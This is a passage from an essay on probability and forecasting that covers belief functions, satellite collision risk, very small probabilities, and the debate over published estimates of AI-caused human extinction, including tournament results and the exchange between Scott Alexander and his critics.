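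Someone who starts with even odds and accepts the factor of 20 becomes 95% sure of a lab leak from this one observation. The post's author objects that nobody had counted how often researchers make insertions of this kind. The true frequency could be 1 in 1,000, which would make the 10% a hundred times too high. If the factor of 20 came from comparing 10% with 0.5%, the corrected factor would be 0.2, and the insertion would be evidence against a lab leak. He also thinks that "it would be overconfident to say less than 10%" sounds modest but can introduce a strong conclusion unnoticed.

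There is a good case for using a guess, because the right number to use for an unknown frequency is the average of the possible values, each weighted by how likely you think it is. If you think 0.1%, 1% and 29% are equally likely, the average is about 10%, and dividing it by 0.5% gives a factor of 20. The chance that the frequency is only 0.1% is not an objection, because the average already allows for it. The average also allows for a frequency of 29%, which would make the factor 58.

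But the defence shows that the factor of 20 comes almost entirely from the third case, since in the other two the insertion is weak evidence or points the other way. Anyone who uses the factor should be able to explain why researchers might make this kind of insertion 29% of the time. If the three possibilities were 0.1%, 1% and 10% instead, the factor would be about 7. Rootclaim's stated reason, as the post quotes it, supports being unsure about the frequency, but it doesn't support an average of 10% over 4% or 1%.

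The proposed remedy is to treat the evidence as impossible to evaluate and remain uncertain. But leaving the insertion out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming it is equally likely under both theories, which is also a guess. It would be better to report how the conclusion changes as the guess varies from 0.1% to 29%. The theorem can't settle the dispute, because it concerns beliefs about a continuous quantity, while this question has two possible answers and the complaint is about a made-up input.

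### Belief that need not add up to 1

The proof relied on additivity, which means that if a collision gets very little probability, a miss has to get the rest. Martin concludes that the solution is to let people withhold belief from both.

*Belief functions* do this. Arthur Dempster developed them in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended them in a 1976 book, so the approach is often called Dempster-Shafer theory. You divide a total of 1 among sets of possible outcomes, rather than among the outcomes themselves. The amount you give to a set is support for the truth being somewhere in it that doesn't favor any smaller set inside it. The *belief* in a claim is the total given to sets in which every outcome makes the claim true. Its *plausibility* is the total given to sets in which at least one outcome makes it true, which equals 1 minus the belief that the claim is false.

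Suppose there is a 60% chance that a tracking station is working. If it is working, its reading shows that two satellites will miss each other. If it is broken, the reading means nothing. You would give 0.6 to "miss" and 0.4 to "miss or collision".

| | Collision | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | 0.6 |
| Plausibility | 0.4 | 1 |

The two beliefs sum to 0.6, and the missing 0.4 represents the possibility that the evidence is worthless. Someone who knew nothing would assign all the weight to "miss or collision", so both beliefs would be 0. Someone using additive probabilities must divide the 0.4 between the two outcomes. If she knows that only 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision, she should assign nearly all of it to "miss". So a belief function is most useful to people who have no good base rate, because using one when a good base rate is available throws away information.

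It also gives up a single number to act on. The operator still has to decide whether to move, and she can't do that from "somewhere between 0 and 0.4" alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends additivity with bets, but these don't refute her if she treats the 0.6 as the most she would pay for a ticket on "miss" and the plausibility of 1 as the least she would accept for selling one. Martin notes that lower probabilities of a suitable kind can't lead to a sure loss. The argument from accuracy is harder to answer. If we score her beliefs of 0 in a collision and 0.6 in a miss as credences, 0.2 and 0.8 would be closer to the truth whatever happens. A defender has to reply that a belief of 0 in a collision is not an estimate of how likely it is.

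### Limiting how often a false claim gets strong support

Dropping additivity doesn't prevent false confidence by itself, because someone could still assign non-additive beliefs badly. Martin and his collaborator Chuanhai Liu therefore add a condition that they call *validity*. For every claim A, whenever θ is not in A, the belief $b_Y(A)$ must satisfy

$$P_\theta\{b_Y(A) > 1-\alpha\} \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } \alpha.$$

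A false claim can get more than 95% belief in at most 5% of data sets, and more than 99% in at most 1%.

For the satellites, one way to meet the condition is to draw circles around the estimated position. Each circle has a known chance of containing the true position, and that chance rises with the circle's size. The belief in a miss is the chance for the largest circle that doesn't touch the collision disc. The table compares this belief with the usual probability for a combined size of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 100 metres.

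| Tracking error | Probability of a miss | Belief in a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 99.98% | 98.9% |
| 70 m | 99.63% | 56% |
| 100 m | 99.70% | 33% |
| 340 m | 99.96% | 3% |
| 1,000 m | 99.995% | 0.4% |

As the data get worse, belief in a miss falls towards zero, while the probability of a miss rises back towards certainty. Belief in a collision is zero in every row because the estimate is always a miss.

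The circles are cautious because they guard against false confidence in every claim about the position, including claims no operator would ask about. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, propose a method for the distance alone. Their confidence in a collision is the chance that two satellites at exactly the collision distance would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the one observed. In their example, with a combined size of 2, a tracking error of 2.5 and an estimated miss distance of 5, the usual probability of a collision is about 5%, their confidence in one is 22%, and its plausibility under the circle method is 49%.

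They tested their method by simulating satellites on course to barely collide, with 100,000 data sets for each level of tracking error. As the error grew, the usual method assigned more and more confidence to a miss. Their method assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss only 5% of the time.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021), Martin, Balch and Ferson replied that this method can also produce false confidence. If the true distance is 2, it tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they admitted that satellite operators don't care about such claims, only about whether the distance is small enough for a collision. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) concludes that a method can prevent dilution without removing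 every kind of false confidence, and describes the wider worry as somewhat exaggerated for satellites. That seems right for the collision question, but Martin's stricter condition makes more sense for someone writing general-purpose software, who can't know what its users will ask.

### What the safer rules cost

Balch and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule. An operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, sized to contain the true position in all but a share α of cases, and moves a satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. If the ellipsoids don't overlap and the satellites still collide, at least one ellipsoid must not have contained its satellite's true position, so this can happen in at most 2α of encounters. The limit holds even if every encounter is a collision course, so the rule works without a prior.

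The same reasoning covers a single *confidence region*, a region drawn by a method whose regions contain the truth at least 1 − α of the time. One rule assigns a belief of 1 − α to the region and to every larger region containing it, and a belief of 0 to everything else. A false claim can then get support only when the region misses the truth, which happens at most α of the time. But the rule loses almost all detail, because it assigns the same belief whether the region barely overlaps the disc or is centred on it.

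It also makes operators move satellites more often when their data are worse, even if the danger is no greater. Morris and colleagues report that a similar rule, which moves a satellite unless the data contradict a collision at the 1 in 10,000 level, would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as current practice. Many operators would find the extra work unacceptable even at the 1 in 100 level. At 1 in 10, the rule would avoid at least as large a share of collisions as current practice does. It would also give each satellite the same protection, whereas the usual threshold gives one satellite 39% and another 71%.

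Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Balch gave his standard in C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020): "Prove to me this conjunction [close approach] will not result in a collision." Hejduk and colleagues think operators should assume a miss until they have good evidence otherwise, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and most would not prevent a collision. They compare this to car safety, where governments could prevent many more deaths by requiring heavier cars and setting much lower speed limits but choose not to. Both positions are reasonable. Which is better depends on how bad a collision would be and on the drawbacks of manoeuvring, so a computed probability can't settle the question alone.

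These guarantees all require a model of how often each possible truth would produce the data. Engineers can build one for satellites because they know roughly how large their sensors' errors are. Nobody has such a model for the origin of a virus, so Rootclaim could not have used the ellipsoids or the validity condition to decide what to do with its 10%.

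## Probabilities for rare and unprecedented events

Satellite operators know roughly how large their tracking errors are, but for some questions no such information exists. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to base a probability on, yet people publish probabilities of extinction and ask governments to act on them. Calibration studies are little help because they mostly tested probabilities well away from zero, as the Good Judgment Project's tournament did.

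### The humble cosmologist

A thought experiment shows what can go wrong when someone turns ignorance into a number. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation that will be switched off. He answers that he has no idea. When pressed, he says only that the chance is above $10^{-100}$ and that he can't guess even its order of magnitude. So he spreads his belief evenly over the powers of ten, putting 1% on a chance between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{-99}$, 1% on the next power of ten, and so on up to 1% on a chance between 10% and 100%. The average of this distribution is about 1 in 230, and a headline then gives that figure as his predicted chance of shutdown.

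He protests that his median was $10^{-50}$. But the journalist's arithmetic is right. If someone spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten from $a$ up to 1, the mean is

$$\int_a^1 r\cdot\frac{1}{r\,\ln(1/a)}\,dr = \frac{1-a}{\ln(1/a)},$$

which is about 1/230 when $a$ is $10^{-100}$. Nearly all of it comes from the top. The slice between 10% and 100% has 1% of his belief and an average risk of about 39%, so it supplies 0.39 of the 0.43 percentage points. The 98 slices below a 1% risk supply about a hundredth of the total between them.

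So the mean depends heavily on how many smaller guesses he includes and hardly at all on how tiny they are. If he had started at $10^{-1000}$, the top slice would have had only 0.1% of his belief, and the mean would have been about 1 in 2,300. He picked $10^{-100}$ only because it seemed too small to argue about. Suppose an inventor offers him a machine that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the mean, he should switch it on if his range starts at $10^{-100}$ and leave it off if it starts at $10^{-1000}$.

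One reply is that he chose a bad prior. The mean of a prior meant to express ignorance shouldn't depend on an arbitrary lowest value, but the mean of his prior shrinks towards zero as that value does. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown chance, has a mean of 50%, which is reasonable for an unfamiliar coin but absurd for a simulation shutdown. As with Vallinder's urn of unknown colours, the probability depends on how one represents ignorance.

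His prior also leaves out the fact that humanity has lasted about 3,000 centuries. If the risk is a chance per century, high risks make such a long survival very unlikely, and updating his prior on it cuts the mean from 1 in 230 to about 1 in 665,000. (Some people would object that survival isn't evidence, because nobody would be around to notice a shutdown.) His original estimate had very little weight, since one obvious fact can change it by a factor of nearly 3,000.

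The other reply is that the mean is the right number to act on. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is at least 10%, his overall probability can't be below 1 in 1,000, however safe the other 99% of cases are. The median has no such justification, and it can change with how the problem is described. In Dorst's urn of 60 two-headed and 40 two-tailed coins, each coin's chance of heads is either 100% or 0%, so the median chance is 100%. But anyone betting on a coin from that urn should use the mean, 60%.

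The two replies are compatible. His stated beliefs do imply that mean, but he probably didn't hold them. If the journalist had asked whether he gave a 1% chance to a risk of at least 10%, he might well have said no. If he had said yes, "1% chance that we are in serious danger" would have been a better headline than "1 in 230", because it suggests finding out whether we are in the 1%, just as it was worth paying for a practice toss of the unknown coin.

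In a survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, 42 people gave probabilities for six steps that would together end with an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. The essay argues that "means are misleading" in such cases, gives 1.6% as its best estimate, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

A smaller example shows how both figures can come from the same beliefs. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each step's chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The overall risk is then equally likely to be 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. The mean is 25%, but in three of the four cases the risk is below 10%, because one unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely. Someone who has to decide today whether to insure against the disaster should use 25%. Someone who can first find out which steps are likely should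 do that, as the essay recommends. The essay's point about the distribution is a good reason to do research, but it doesn't justify replacing 18.7% with 1.6% in a decision that can't wait.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have another problem, which doesn't depend on priors. They usually come from an argument or a model, and the argument might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked this out for risks such as the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, then

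$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

A safety report normally gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of the event X if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, and that one such report in a thousand contains a serious error. The table shows how the overall probability of X depends on the probability we should give it if the argument fails.

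| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

In the top two rows, almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of error. Making the calculation more exact would not reduce this risk, but checking it with an independent argument would.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point with an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A reader with no other evidence should be far less sure, because the chance that the modellers have made a bad mistake is much higher than one in a billion. Alexander distinguishes confidence inside an argument from confidence outside it, which allows for the argument itself being wrong. Friedman's officials and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were both often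 wrong when they claimed to be certain, which supports his point.

Stating a tiny probability can still be reasonable. In the bottom row of the table, the possibility of error only doubles the figure, because a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. A teapot is still safe even if someone's proof that it won't explode is flawed. Some arguments are also much more reliable than others. A careful person with a calculator could probably go through the first thousand odd numbers, say which are prime, and make at most one mistake. Critics of Alexander's post worried that readers would use it to raise the probability of every far-fetched idea to 1%, which would bring back the cosmologist's problem.

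So it helps to ask how likely the disaster would be if the safety argument failed. For colliders, cosmic rays provide other evidence, because they have hit the Earth and the stars with enormous energies for billions of years without destroying them. There may be no comparable evidence for a new technology.

### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

The most prominent probabilities for unprecedented events are for human extinction caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 25% chance of extinction within a few decades given by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, with experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe is easier to cause than extinction, so the two views are even further apart than these figures suggest. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026)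 mocks people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads and make up a number instead.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a personal record of good judgement, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

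Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because they have data on thousands of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a *reference class*. Choosing one always takes some judgement, and it gets harder as events get more unusual. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could still count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such comparisons in geopolitics. But the classes people suggest for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are very little help in judging whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it.

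A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No similar theory describes how technology and governments will develop, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters who also allow for errors in their models are bound to be guessing, since no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. This is slightly overstated, because forecasters can check how often similar models have failed. For AI, though, deciding which models are similar raises the reference class problem again.

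Their concern is with governments acting on such forecasts. They don't claim that unique events can't have probabilities, and they don't object to forecasts made as an academic exercise or to help private companies. If a government announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before doing anything about it. They say a state that wants to restrict AI development likewise owes an explanation of its evidence to the people who would lose by the restrictions. This part of the argument would still apply if the forecasters were right.

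### How long it takes to find a bad forecaster of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's probabilities for rare events if the forecaster can't explain them. Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They estimate that F would need to answer about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion to have the same chance of a better Brier score.

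The numbers are this large because G is wrong on only 1% of questions, and then by less than a percentage point. If G's lowest forecast is $\varepsilon$, F's average advantage per question is about $\varepsilon^2/4$ on the logarithmic score and $\varepsilon^3/3$ on the Brier score. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, those are 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, so distinguishing F's advantage from luck takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ questions for the logarithmic score and $1/\varepsilon^6$ for the Brier score.

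But this assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they give identical forecasts 99% of the time, and most of the luck cancels out. What remains is the variation in the gap between their scores, which has a standard deviation of about $\varepsilon/2$ per question on the logarithmic score and $\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{3}$ on the Brier score. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead is then

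$$N_{\log} \approx \left(1.645\cdot\frac{\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon^2/4}\right)^2 \approx 110{,}000, \qquad N_{\text{Brier}} \approx \left(1.645\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2/\sqrt3}{\varepsilon^3/3}\right)^2 \approx 80{,}000.$$

So about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. About 1,000 of them would concern events with a true chance below 1%. Around five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

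That is still far beyond any human record, since even the Good Judgment Project had only 344 questions. But F and G agree on the other 99,000 questions, so a tournament made up only of long shots could tell them apart with about 1,000. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is even easier to detect. If his forecasts were right, 300 unrelated events that he put at 1% would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time.

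Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the case when they call this kind of error empirically undetectable. It can be tested for, though doing so takes a lot of resources and nobody seems to have done it on a large scale. The reference class remains a problem, because someone who is excellent at forecasting unlikely election results and earthquakes may have no special insight into extinction.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They give a weaker reason too, which is that scoring rules encourage a forecaster with a wide range of estimates to report a number towards the top of it. A footnote explains that the best report is the mean of the range, while the median might be closer to what we intuitively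 mean by "true belief". This is another form of the cosmologist's complaint, and reporting the mean is not a bias when the estimate is used to decide what to do.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful attempt to estimate such probabilities ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to debate 59 questions about long-run threats. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and the rest were *superforecasters*, who had done exceptionally well in short-term forecasting tournaments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally debated them in mixed groups and submitted them again.

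Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting the end of the world, so the organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would close by 2024 and 2030, for persuasive arguments, and for guessing what other participants would say. This last method, called *reciprocal scoring*, has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some settings where researchers could check.

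According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament defined a "catastrophe" as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The AI forecasts below come from the same tournament.

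| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI figures also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the organisers' graph.

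The two groups agreed much more closely when they could base their forecasts on history. They made similar forecasts of global warming, and one group put the chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic at 8% while the other put it at 4%. They disagreed more about events that have never happened, such as a global nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI. This is what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

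In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did almost nothing to close the gap between participants' forecasts. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, knowing that any embarrassing result was decades away. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

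The format may also partly explain why the forecasters didn't converge. Participants complained that the organisers had spread their attention over too many questions, that replies took a week or more, and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But in a later project, the institute had worried and sceptical forecasters work together to find out what they disagreed about, and they still didn't converge. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they could find was expected to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them.

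A survey alongside the tournament gives a stronger reason to distrust such numbers. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then asked the same kind of question after giving people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and had them fill in X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

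People who had thought about the question for months would surely be harder to sway, and superforecasters are used to small probabilities, but nobody tested them in the same way. Even a much weaker effect, such as a factor of ten, would be larger than the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters.

### How the early questions turned out

Survival until 2100 will hardly settle who was right, because it is only about 1.03 times more likely under a 0.38% forecast of extinction than under a 3% forecast. Extinction would favour the 3% forecast by a factor of eight, but nobody would be left to compare the two. The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

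By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had closed, counting the parts of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that everybody had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
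|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were unrelated, they would be about 65 times more likely under the specialists' forecasts. But faster progress in AI raises all four, so the evidence clearly favours the specialists by much less than 65 to 1. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when scoring predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were again the most pessimistic, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

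Superforecasters came closer than specialists on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology had expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters had, but they were right only about AI.

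The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. On average, neither did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The most important finding for the extinction estimates is that people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how high or low their long-run risk estimates were.

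The specialists' better record on AI is still some reason to move towards their view, but not enough to adopt it completely. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the specialists' 3%. So the groups disagree about what powerful AI would do as well as how soon it will come, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about what it would do.

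Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun publishing AI-made forecasts of catastrophes. A program could answer thousands of questions about unlikely events, far more than a person could, which makes the test of F and G practical if somebody collects enough questions with known answers. Alexander adds that it remains to be seen how well the programs' skill carries over to less ordinary questions, so the reference class problem applies to them as much as to superforecasters.

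### What forecasters reply

Forecasters who defend giving probabilities for unprecedented events point out that people who refuse to give one still act as if some range of probabilities were right. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a claim about probabilities, so it is fair to ask how large the increase would be and how they know. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. When a reader asked whether policies should also be good ones if the risk is high, they answered that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom. This is a serious principle, but it is a political one and doesn't lower the risk.

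For some decisions, the disputed estimates lead to the same answer. With 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Either would justify a great deal of spending on prevention, if the spending worked. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, and many other dangers should then come first. So the gap between the two medians matters less than whether the estimates could be thousands of times too high. The survey with two question formats suggests this is a real possibility.

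Forecasters also argue that numerical probabilities make them accountable. If the superforecasters had written that an Olympiad gold by 2025 was "unlikely", they could now say that unlikely things happen. Because they wrote 2.3%, anyone can see that the specialists did better. Forecasts of extinction itself never provide this accountability. Only related forecasts of earlier events do, which is why some forecasters think it is most useful to ask what would change somebody's mind.

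One defender of such probabilities imagines two people who disagree about the chance of extinction from AI. The sceptic puts it at one in a million and the worried person at 10%. Both would worry more after an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

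The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance that an attack causes extinction already give a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake is in the example, not in any real person's beliefs, but it helps the defender's case because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

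Even a well-estimated probability can mislead, because a forecast of extinction depends partly on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. If astronomers were certain that engineers would deflect any large asteroid, they could put the risk of an impact near zero, but it would be a disaster to conclude that nobody needs to work on deflection. With AI, there is no clear line between preventing a disaster and ordinary product development, since companies want controllable systems anyway. Two people who both say 3% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of preventive effort. To help a government decide on a policy, a forecaster would have to give at least two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it.

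## When precise forecasts earn their precision

Researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of forecasts of elections, wars and treaties, which can be checked within months. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked in time for anyone to learn from the results. People who defend exact numbers rely partly on this record of scored forecasts and partly on arguments about the purpose of giving a number.

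### Scott Alexander's defence and its critics

Scott Alexander gave five arguments for exact numbers in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He was answering people who think probabilities make sense only for repeatable events, such as drawing balls from an urn.

The simplest argument for precise forecasts is that numbers can express differences in likelihood that words leave out. A team of engineers might conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but the same phrase describes their chances of reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Space agencies would act differently if the chance for Mars were 5% rather than 25%, and whole percentages let the engineers say which it is.

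*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how a forecast given in words misled President Kennedy in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

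Alexander also denies that a probability has to show how much the speaker knows. He would say 50% for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for an unidentified process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, if someone had secretly labelled half of its outcomes "heads". The number describes the balance between the outcomes. Similarly, people accept a plain "no" when they ask whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although there is far more evidence for the first answer, and they can ask about the evidence separately.

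Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani replied in an episode of their podcast, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, that it is insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and that the speaker has no idea. Their complaint is fair, because people who see a number in a report often can't ask which meaning was intended. But in Alexander's examples the 50% comes from symmetry, not from ignorance alone, since swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would change nothing.

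Alexander forgets this when he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. "Destroys the world" and "doesn't" are not interchangeable labels, and as with the urn of unknown colours, the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. This mistake barely affects his argument, because he adds that nobody is really that ignorant. Everyone knows, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

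Alexander's best evidence is a group of forecasters called Samotsvety. If they give a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, he says, that figure differs from 38% because events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and because prediction markets and other good forecasters arrive at similar figures. The figure also goes up when impeachment becomes more likely, and an oil trader who used it would do better than one who guessed. Alexander sees nothing wrong with calling it the chance of impeachment, and suggests that anyone with a metaphysical objection call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

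This is a good answer to people who think that one-off events can't have probabilities. But he then gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy humanity by 2100, and nobody has shown that this number has the same properties. Like the other published estimates of extinction risk, it can't be checked against a run of similar cases. The 20% may be a fair summary of his opinion, but Samotsvety's record doesn't show that it is accurate.

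Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, objects to this kind of borrowing. Masrani's own research is on Bayesian methods in machine learning, and the objection is to numbers that no data constrain, not to Bayesian statistics. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that there is roughly a one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%. Neither has given a reason, and the same defence would support any number. The fact that some people forecast well doesn't make either number better justified.

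Alexander agrees that a probability is not an argument. He compares saying that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe with saying that climatologists believe global warming is real. From either statement, you learn that someone knowledgeable has found some arguments convincing, and people who want the arguments should read them. So the dispute is mostly about how much an expert's opinion is worth when nobody has tested the expert on similar questions. Such an opinion is surely worth something, but less than Samotsvety's 17%.

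Masrani also denies that people need probabilities to act. Alexander had imagined a president who hears that a flying saucer will land within a day and does nothing because there is no model of alien visits. A real president would put the military on alert, and Alexander thinks this implies a judgement about what aliens are likely to do. Masrani argues that the president would think of several responses, criticise them, ask advisers to do the same, and choose whichever survived.

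One clear advantage of this method is that it encourages people to look for new options. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time or take leave, instead of weighing quitting against staying. Still, criticising a plan usually means saying that it probably won't work, which is a judgement of probability without a number. If two plans survive criticism, someone will want to know which is more likely to succeed.

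The podcast's notes also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who says that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government adviser Dominic Cummings found that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. Officials facing a new disease want to know how it spreads and how they can stop it, as well as how many cases to expect. This is a good reason to give them explanations along with a forecast, but not a reason to make the forecast less precise.

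### What rounding does to accuracy

The argument about vocabulary holds only if the finer distinctions mean something, and many people who work in intelligence have doubted that they do. Lowenthal, who wrote an influential textbook on the subject, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding makes forecasts less accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each percentage with the middle of a wider band and compared the Brier scores before and after.

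The researchers took the bands from American intelligence reports. Verbs such as "we judge" indicate little more than that a claim is probably true, so they divide the probability scale in two. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into three. The official phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", divide it into seven bands of unequal width, and the researchers also tried seven equal ones. With two bands, a forecast of 97% is rounded to 75%, the middle of the upper band. If the event happens, the forecast's score worsens from 0.0009 to 0.0625.

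The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median across questions in brackets.

| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 12% (7%) | 31% (22%) |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 6% (4%) | 15% (10%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 18% (11%) | 49% (30%) |
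| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40% (10%) | 236% (55%) | 562% (142%) |

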